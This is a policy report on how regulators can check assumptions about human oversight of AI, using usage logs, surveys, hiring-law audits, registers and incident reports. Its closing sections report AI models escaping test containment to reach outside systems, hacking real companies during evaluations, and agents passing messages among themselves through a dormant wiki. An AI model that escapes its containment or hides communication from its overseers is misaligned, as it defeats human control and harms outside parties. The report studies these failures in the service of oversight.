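Anthropic interprets its figures as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. On this interpretation, the rise in interruptions shows that experienced users are still paying attention. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave the rise less weight, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

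The figures fit either reading, because an interruption rate per turn depends on how long the turns are. If a new user's turns average one minute and an experienced user's average two, interrupting 5% of the new user's turns means stepping in once every 20 minutes of the agent's work. Interrupting 9% of the experienced user's turns means stepping in slightly less often, about once every 22 minutes. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that Claude Code's default settings push newcomers towards approving every step.

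The users with the most sessions may also differ from those with the fewest. The auto-approval figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Some of these heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start.

Only some interruptions are corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or correct something (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other users stopped Claude because they had what they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

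Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic counts this as a form of oversight but concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments, which is the usual weakness of relying on a system to detect its own limits.

What would settle the matter is the catch rate, but the study doesn't give one for either style of supervision.

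The fall in human involvement from 87% to 67% on harder tasks is more worrying than the 73% average. A person can't easily approve every step of a job that has hundreds of them, so involvement drops on the tasks with the most to check. However, complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, and a firm's staff may review the finished work where Anthropic can't see them.

Anthropic advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action, and to ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, and approvals slow them down, so one would expect it to prefer that advice. Its evidence also comes mostly from programming, where people can run the result to see whether it works, while a caseworker can't test a benefits decision that way.

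### Approval prompts

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By then, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

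Because most prompts concern safe, routine commands, an override rate of 3% doesn't prove that users are inattentive, and the limit *c* ≤ *r*/*e* doesn't help here. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a user could refuse every dangerous one and still approve 97% of prompts.

Anthropic planted errors in a coding study. It had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

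Like other results from planted errors, this one may not carry over to real work, where developers have more to lose but presumably see fewer dangerous commands. Anthropic also had an interest in a low human score, because it published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the choice of testers does not easily explain the decline within sessions, since the same kind of people received the earlier and later prompts.

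The assumption that clicking "approve" means someone has checked the command therefore looks false for this product. Experienced users may have given up little when they stopped approving each step, though this doesn't show that they catch more problems by watching.

Users did push back on plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. Some of those rejections will have been about taste, but users evidently read the plans. A plan involves a decision that the user cares about, while the hundredth permission prompt interrupts their work. Rules could therefore require fewer, larger approvals, although a reviewer who reads only the plan won't see a dangerous command that the agent adds later.

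In Anthropic's June study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Claude took around ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

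A law that requires a person to make "the decision" must specify which decision, because a choice as serious as deleting a customer database can be an execution decision. The study also left out non-interactive use, where an agent runs without anyone exchanging messages with it. Anthropic says this use makes up a substantial share of activity. Assumptions about human oversight are most likely to be false there.

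### Products that people use for something else

The AI Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider states, and logs can show how far people depart from that purpose. In Claude Code, a coding agent, the share of sessions spent on writing documents or analysing data roughly doubled between October 2025 and April 2026, from about 10% to 20%. Management, sales and legal occupations grew fastest among users outside software. Most of this use is harmless, but some of it could amount to a change of purpose that triggers a provider's duties.

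*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of a general chatbot by economists at OpenAI and academic co-authors, used automated classifiers to sort messages by topic. It put 5.7% of messages under health, fitness, beauty or self-care and 1.9% under relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so these shares come to roughly 1 billion and 340 million messages a week, respectively. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were for these purposes.

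A use can look rare as a share of messages but common as a share of users. In *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), OpenAI reported that a little over 5% of ChatGPT messages were about healthcare, and that about one in four of its regular users asked about healthcare in a given week. A regulator estimating how many people are exposed to bad health advice needs the share of users, although a provider could cite the share of messages to call health advice a marginal use.

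Neither figure shows that people treat a chatbot as a doctor, because asking what an insurer's letter means also counts as asking about healthcare. Logs end when the conversation does, so an authority would have to ask users whether they then saw a doctor. The figures do undermine the idea that a provider's statement of purpose describes how people use its chatbot. Medical device rules start from the maker's intention, so they may never apply to a chatbot whose provider says it is not for diagnosis, whatever a quarter of its users do with it each week. The AI Act requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only for high-risk systems. A provider that has published such figures can't easily argue that nobody foresaw the use.

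### Surveys by financial regulators

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed British financial firms about AI in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. In the 2024 survey, 75% of firms used AI and 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, according to *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024), a summary by the technology trade association techUK. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relied on the 75% figure while the 2026 survey was under way. The 2026 results, published on 26 October, put adoption at 86%, according to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026).

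The 2026 round, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), also covered agents. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the Financial Times, says that 80% of the firms had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within the next year. About 100 regulated firms completed the full questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported.

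The 2% is therefore about two firms. Even if the hundred firms were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. A bigger problem is that respondents probably describe their firm's policy, under which an employee approves what the agent does. Judging by the Claude Code logs, many employees have probably told the program to stop asking for approval, so a firm can honestly report low autonomy when its staff have given the agent much more.

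The answers about suppliers deserve more trust because they reflect badly on the firms that gave them. Third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports the same figure. Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. Reed and his co-authors found that regulation in four areas assumes a firm can assess the technology it buys, but most of the firms here say they can't, or at least don't.

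The FCA's Mills Review, published in June 2026, found that AI would change financial services in four main ways, according to Banking Dive: AI would become more autonomous and more central to firms' operations, agents would lead customers' dealings with firms, competition would shift, and fraud would grow. The review recommends that regulators monitor the move towards autonomy and adapt their frameworks as it happens. A survey every two years is a slow way to monitor this, given that Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled in three months.

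### Financial regulators' doubts about the human in the loop

Some financial regulators have begun to question whether they should rely on a person in the loop at all. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested in May 2026 that it matters more for a firm to retain overall accountability. A global survey of regulators, firms and vendors went further and called "traditional manual oversight" a poor fit for AI in finance, according to *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The survey warned that as decisions become more automated, errors become harder to detect and may spread further.

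Holding a bank accountable for the whole system is a reasonable response to the evidence on catch rates, because it gives the bank a reason to test its software, limit what an agent can do and compensate customers. None of these measures depends on a tired employee noticing one bad output among hundreds.

But accountability rests on factual assumptions too. A senior manager can answer for a system only if the firm knows enough about it to control it, and three quarters of the British firms don't claim to know their suppliers' systems in depth. Accountability also works mostly after the harm, through fines and compensation. That may be enough when a bank wrongly refuses a loan it can grant later, but it does much less about the market disruption regulators fear if many firms' agents react to the same signal at once.

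### What the data protection regulator asked

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ran a call for evidence on AI agents from 8 October to 20 November 2026. The 37-page document has six themes, and the ICO will use the answers for guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO takes such codes into account when it enforces the law.

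In a second article, Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted the requests.

| Theme | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | 5 | Logs that record which agent acted and reveal tampering |
| Transparency | 8 | Summaries and audit trails of what an agent did, and with whose data |
| Accountability | 5 | What developers should tell deployers about their legal roles |
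| Automated decision-making | 5 | How logs support lawful decisions that run through several stages |
| Fairness and purpose limitation | 3 | Real assessments of whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one |
| Lawful processing | 4 | How firms justify training the models that coordinate other agents |

Seven more questions cover adoption, barriers and benefits, including whether uncertainty about data protection law has delayed or stopped a deployment. The ICO asks mainly how protections work in practice, whereas the White House asked which rules hinder AI. The ICO's call has the same self-selection problem, since a firm whose agents run unsupervised is unlikely to report it.

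The questions about logs are the most promising. If the final code expects firms to record what an agent did and who stepped in, an inspector could later use those records to measure human involvement instead of asking about it. For now, a firm can describe a good logging system without saying how often anyone reads the logs.

The day the call opened, ICO official Richard Nevinson set out the regulator's position on responsibility: "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agents, the ICO had doubted that members of the public have the skills to govern an agent themselves, and had placed responsibility on suppliers. That removes one doubtful premise, that consumers can competently supervise their own agents, before anyone writes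 it into a rule.

An earlier ICO inquiry, into recruitment, shows why an authority should not simply ask firms whether a person makes the decisions. It concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions", without meaningful human involvement. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* notes that employers do not realise they are making such decisions, so they would sincerely answer no if a questionnaire asked whether they do.

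### What logs and surveys miss

Usage logs don't record what happens outside the logged system. Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review an agent's work afterwards, so people may have carefully reviewed some of the 27% of tool calls with no apparent human involvement. Logs can also overstate oversight, because a person who appears in the transcript may not be paying attention. Researchers can't calculate from the logs how far these two errors offset each other.

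Each provider also has data only on its own customers. Anthropic's are heavily weighted towards programmers, and people who use other companies' agents, or models that run on a firm's own machines, may behave differently. The 73% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of human involvement in AI agents generally.

Surveys can reach all of these firms, but one person usually answers for the whole firm. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. People who use a tool so little are poorly placed to describe how their staff work with it. Executives also expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. These are predictions, but there is no reason to think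 the two groups would agree about who checks what today.

Firms also have a stake in what they report. A bank that tells its supervisor that agents act without review may invite an inspection. Providers decide which figures to publish and when, and Anthropic released its least flattering numbers on human approval in an article about the product that replaces that approval. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but providers may hold equally informative figures that, without a product launch, they have had no reason to release.

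Regulators could reduce these problems by asking for specific figures that an inspector can compare with the firm's records, such as how many outputs each reviewer handled last Tuesday and how many she changed. A broad question like "Is there meaningful human involvement?" makes it easy to answer yes. Asking both reviewers and their managers the same questions would show where practice differs from policy. Regulators could then collect a week of logs, with personal data removed, from a random sample of firms to learn how far to trust the other firms' answers.

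## Audits of compliance with AI laws

An authority that doubts a firm's survey answers can check whether the firm has done what a law requires. The best-documented check of this kind for AI concerns New York City's Local Law 144, which in July 2023 became the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Most employers that researchers have checked have published no audit, but nobody knows how many of them were legally required to publish one.

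### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's law covers "automated employment decision tools", which employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an employer may use such a tool only if it has had the tool audited for bias within the past year, published information about the audit, and notified candidates. The DCWP enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

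The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If software advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 warrants a closer look under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

New York City's AI hiring law covers software only if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP's rules limit this to relying on the software's output alone, weighing it more heavily than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other evidence. DCWP had first proposed a broader scope, according to *New York City's Law for Disclosure of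 AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), in which NYSSCPA, an accountants' society, summarizes press coverage.

Whether the law applies therefore depends on how an employer uses the software as well as on what the software does. An employer that gives the software's score 33% of the weight, experience 33% and the interview 34% needs no audit, but one that gives the same software's score 40%, more than any other factor, does. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision.

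The official weight given to a score can also be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, the software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications. The score may count for little in the choice among those 50, but it alone ruled out the other 950. Under DCWP's rules, that first cut looks like reliance on the output alone. An employer that thinks of "the decision" as the choice among the 50 could still honestly conclude that a person makes it. According to an auditor quoted by NYSSCPA, other employers claim an exemption because their tool doesn't entirely replace human judgement. They have misread the law, which also covers tools that substantially assist that judgement.

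### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), researchers looked for the required documents as a job seeker would. They started with employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added others such as the 100 top-ranked internship providers, removed those far from New York, and drew 391 at random. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

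The study found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

Wright and colleagues found no audit for the other 373 employers, but they did not conclude that these employers had broken the law. An employer without a visible audit may have no hiring software, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it keeps private or has posted somewhere obscure. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is a violation because they don't know whether the law applies. For the same reason, outsiders can't calculate a compliance rate, although they can count the employers that comply.

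When Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, not for jobs in New York. Other employers also backed away from the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Some audits may therefore be missing because the law led employers to avoid the tools.

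A search that extended beyond Cornell's recruiters and the law's first months also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find by November 2024, a total of 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies.

The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. A poor ratio can help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit may cost an employer far more than the law's theoretical maximum penalty of $547,500 a year. If the auditors are right, at least some of the missing audits are clear violations.

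### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper. DCWP's staff had not used the agency's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

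*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives the fuller account, though Timko and Schmidt wrote it for a consultancy that sells bias audits. The potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The gap between DCWP's count of one and the state auditors' 17 is good evidence that DCWP missed faults in documents it already had. Because DCWP took the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits, the gap is not evidence about the much larger group that published nothing.

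DCWP learns about that group mainly from complaints, and it gets few. The state's auditors placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if the hotline handled every call correctly, most violations would go unreported, because rejected applicants can't see whether software ranked them or how much the ranking counted. DCWP nevertheless told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

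The agency had never claimed to be well equipped for this work. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), its then head told the city council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. After the state audit, it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violators nobody has complained about. (Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state's auditors concluded that it may.)

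DCWP has since become more aggressive in enforcing other laws, but not visibly in enforcing Local Law 144. Samuel Levine became commissioner in early 2026. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026), given in May, reports an authorised staff of 561, the agency's largest ever, and describes cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees and employment agencies, but does not mention Local Law 144. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against AI harms, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decisions among DCWP's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

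Meanwhile, the New York City Council voted to create an office to audit city agencies' AI tools (*City Council establishes new AI oversight office, other AI initiatives*, 2025). The council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools affect city employees. Neither measure covers private employers.

### Three explanations for a missing audit

An employer may have published nothing because it is not complying with the law, because it has no tool that the law covers, or because the law rests on a false premise about how employers hire.

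| Explanation | What the employer does | Evidence that would point to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Uses a covered tool without publishing an audit | An invoice for an audit that never appeared; settings that give the score the most weight | Enforcement |
| Outside the law | Uses no hiring software, or uses it only for tasks such as scheduling interviews | No relevant vendor contract; recruiters who read every application | None needed |
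| Wrong picture of hiring | Gives the score a modest official weight, but in practice it largely settles who advances | Low-ranked applications that nobody opened | A different definition |

The law rests on at least three assumptions about how the tool is used: that employers can say how much each criterion counts, that they can have the tool properly tested, and that applicants can read the results and decide whether to apply.

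There is already evidence against the last two. Most employers lease their tools, and typically neither they nor the auditors they hire can see the vendor's model and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor or a standards body to work out how to gain access and what evidence to collect. As for applicants, the trained students in Wright and colleagues' study clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often found nothing. None of the published reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. More filings alone would not fix that, although publicity might push vendors to sell fairer tools.

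No published study has tested the first part, about the weights. A regulator could do so with three kinds of evidence.

Vendor contracts are the easiest evidence to check. They show whether an employer has hiring software and which functions it pays for, but not how recruiters use the scores. That would be enough to clear many employers quickly. The city has no jurisdiction over vendors based elsewhere, so it would have to ask employers for the contracts.

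An inspection can test whether a hiring score matters more than its official weight. The inspector takes one vacancy and compares every applicant's score with what happened to the application. If 48 of 50 interviews went to people with the top 60 scores out of 1,000, the score probably mattered more than its official weight of 33% suggests. But a good recruiter might have picked the same people without the score, so records of whether anyone opened the other applications are better evidence. The inspector should also ask when the employer set the weight. If the employer cut it from 40% to 33% in June 2023 and its hiring stayed the same, the cut changed only its legal position.

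Auditors should interview recruiters, not the legal department. It is useful to ask recruiters what they look at first and when they last advanced a candidate the software had ranked low.

Which employers DCWP inspects matters as much as how it inspects them. It has promised interviews and demonstrations, but if it uses them only after complaints, it will learn little about the employers that have posted nothing. A small random sample of those employers would be enough. If inspectors visited 60 and found no violations, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the group were breaking the law.

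### The Dutch algorithm register

Since 2022 the Dutch government has run a public register in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. For its report *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they used or had used. The organisations named 433 systems, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the register.

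No law requires registration and 167 of the systems were still experiments, so the missing 95% aren't violations. Organisations also reported the 433 systems themselves, so both counts leave out software that they don't regard as AI. The court found that organisations have an incentive to class their systems as low-risk. New York's employers have a similar incentive to call their tools exempt.

The Dutch algorithm register grew from 675 algorithms in January to 1,000 by September 2025, according to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament. The letter rejects a legal duty to register for now and says the ministry has asked the government's internal auditors to test whether the register is complete, which the increase in entries doesn't show.

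A compulsory register can still be incomplete. Britain requires central government bodies to publish algorithmic transparency records. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI*, published in April 2026, reports 125. Departments have now published records for all the tools they had identified by March 2025, but any tool that no department identified would still be missing. New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own tools and has no complete inventory, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

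A register entry may also contain too little information to be useful. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines what the Dutch register offers ombudsmen and civil society groups, using the entry for a system called Avola. The entry raised more questions than it answered, and the paper warns that merely declaring a risk assessment may falsely reassure the public. To check a premise about human oversight, a reader would need the entry to include figures such as the system's override rate.

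### How firms put AI rules into practice

Auditors need to know how staff produced a firm's compliance documents, even when every document is in order. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Awareness of ethical and safety problems has grown, and work on them has become more routine. Firms increasingly use toolkits, guidelines and documentation, but staff often lack the training and support to use them well, and the tools often don't fit the product or the way a team works. Such a firm could give an auditor a fairness assessment completed by someone who didn't know how to do one. Deng and colleagues want regulation to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance.

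Their evidence is mostly what practitioners told researchers. Interviews featured in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average, while only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. About 80% of the studies included Americans, and only nine included anyone from Asia. The review also left out studies that looked solely at end users of AI, so it says more about companies that build hiring software than about recruiters who use it. (Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft.)

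Deng and colleagues also suggest that regulators can use the prospect of a law to get firms to build capacity early. If firms do respond early, the law's effects become harder to measure. New York passed Local Law 144 in late 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, after two delays. A comparison of the months just before and after July 2023 would not distinguish an employer that dropped its hiring software in 2022 because of the law from one that had never used any. To detect the change, the city would have needed a count of hiring tools from 2021.

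## Incident reports and databases

Auditors check whether a firm has met its legal duties, but things can still go wrong at a firm that has met them all. Incident reports can capture these failures, which makes them a good place to look for false premises. But nobody designed the existing collections for this purpose, and the two best-known public ones depend largely on what journalists chose to cover.

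### Who reports and what counts

An incident database is a structured collection of reports of harm or near-harm involving AI systems. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020 and is run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a news story or another public account, and editors decide whether it qualifies. They file all reports of the same event under one number. Each incident's entry gives a date, a short description, and the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. Research groups have added more detailed classifications to some entries.

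The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses software instead of volunteers. Its monitor scans the news, and an AI model writes each summary and explains the classification. The monitor separates incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. The hazard category is wide enough to include OpenAI's decision in July 2025 to postpone a model's release for more safety tests. The OECD's entry, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), counts this as a hazard because someone might misuse the model.

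Mandatory schemes put the duty on companies, which know about events that never reach a newspaper.

| Scheme | Who reports | What counts | Who can read the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, subject to editors' review | An alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system | Everyone |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | Harm from an AI system, or an event that could plausibly lead to it | Everyone |
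| US crash-reporting order | Vehicle makers and operators | Specified crashes during or just after the use of an automated system | NHTSA, which publishes an edited version |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | National authorities |
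| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office |

NHTSA, the American vehicle safety agency, issued its crash-reporting order in June 2021. The order covers driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises, and automated driving, in which the system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed control back just before impact. In 2025 NHTSA extended the reporting deadline for serious crashes from one day to five. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance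 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing.

A legal duty to report incidents doesn't guarantee a full account. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

### Reporting under the AI Act

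Article 73 gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider.

The article covers only high-risk systems, and lawmakers have postponed the rules for those, so for now it applies to almost nothing. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) still gave August 2026 as the starting date. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the draft guidance aims to align European reports with the OECD's monitor and its common reporting framework. Weaknesses in the OECD's categories could therefore spread to the European reports.

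Breaches of fundamental rights are the serious incidents that matter most for human oversight, and they are the hardest to notice. Everyone at the scene of a crash knows it has happened, but a wrongful refusal of benefits looks like any other refusal, and the software's provider may never hear of it.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The early record is poor. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that OpenAI failed to submit a required report after its models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

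In another case, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki over two months to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when. The EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. A regulator checking whether people control what agents do should still know about such an event.

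### From a crash to a premise

To use an incident as a test of a rule, a reviewer can work in three steps:

1. State what had to be true at the moment of failure for the rule to protect anyone.
2. Code each of these premises as held, failed or unknown, and note the evidence.
3. Repeat this for other incidents under the same rule, and look for a premise that keeps failing.

In March 2018 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on steered out of its lane near Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier at about 71 miles per hour, killing the driver. American rules allowed such a system on the road without special approval because a human driver remained in charge, the same assumption Volpe's scan found throughout the vehicle standards. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't write the rules, published its findings in 2020.

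| What the rule presumed | What the NTSB found | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was watching the road | He was probably distracted by a game on his phone, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds | Failed |
| An attentive driver would have had time to act | The car began steering towards the barrier roughly six seconds before impact | Probably held |
| The car would detect inattention and correct it | The car's monitoring of the driver was ineffective | Failed |

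The second row helps determine the remedy, because better driver monitoring can prevent the next crash only if an attentive driver would have time to act. A report that lists only "driver error" omits this information.

NHTSA later looked for the pattern across 956 crashes in an investigation of Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. It set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, Autopilot was off or the crash had another cause. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something in front of it although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. NHTSA could determine how long the hazard had been visible for 109 crashes, and in 59 of them it was five seconds or more. Tesla had by then recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

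So the assumption that drivers stay attentive fails repeatedly, and in a recognisable way, but the 211 crashes don't show how often. When a driver notices the car drifting and takes the wheel, there is no crash and no report, so the collection leaves out nearly all the cases where supervision worked. It also leaves out inattentive drivers who happened not to crash.

### Tests that reached outside systems

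Developers test models before releasing them. In tests of hacking ability, they often switch off the safeguards that customers get, to measure everything the model can do. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Until the summer of 2026, many people outside the companies assumed these tests were contained.

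| Company | Outsiders affected | How containment failed | Did the model stop at real systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed in July | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Models broke out of an environment meant to be highly isolated | No |
| Anthropic, from April to July | Three organisations | Test machines had internet access by mistake | One of three models did, after breaking in |
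| Google, in May | Three companies | Some test environments had internet access by mistake | Yes, after gaining access, according to Google |

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models didn't pursue goals of their own. It had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. One model recognised that its target was real and carried on, a second reasoned its way back to believing in the simulation, and the newest stopped. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google also did not consider its case misalignment and said the hacked companies had suffered no damage.

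The assumption that testing is contained combines at least two premises. The first is that the barrier is in place, which was false in the Anthropic and Google cases. The second is that a barrier in place will hold against the model being tested, which was false in the OpenAI case. Checking every connection before a test would address the first problem but do little about the second, which gets harder as models improve.

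A third assumption is that someone would notice an incident. Anthropic found its three incidents only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its old records, and the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed either. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring might have caught the problem sooner.

A reviewer should count the six organisations in the Anthropic and Google cases as evidence of one supplier's weakness rather than six independent failures. The same contractor, Irregular, was involved in both companies' tests. In both, a fictional company's name matched a real web address, and there was unintended internet access. This weakness still matters a great deal if many developers use that supplier, but it is weaker evidence about laboratories that run their own tests.

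### The dispute over the research exemption

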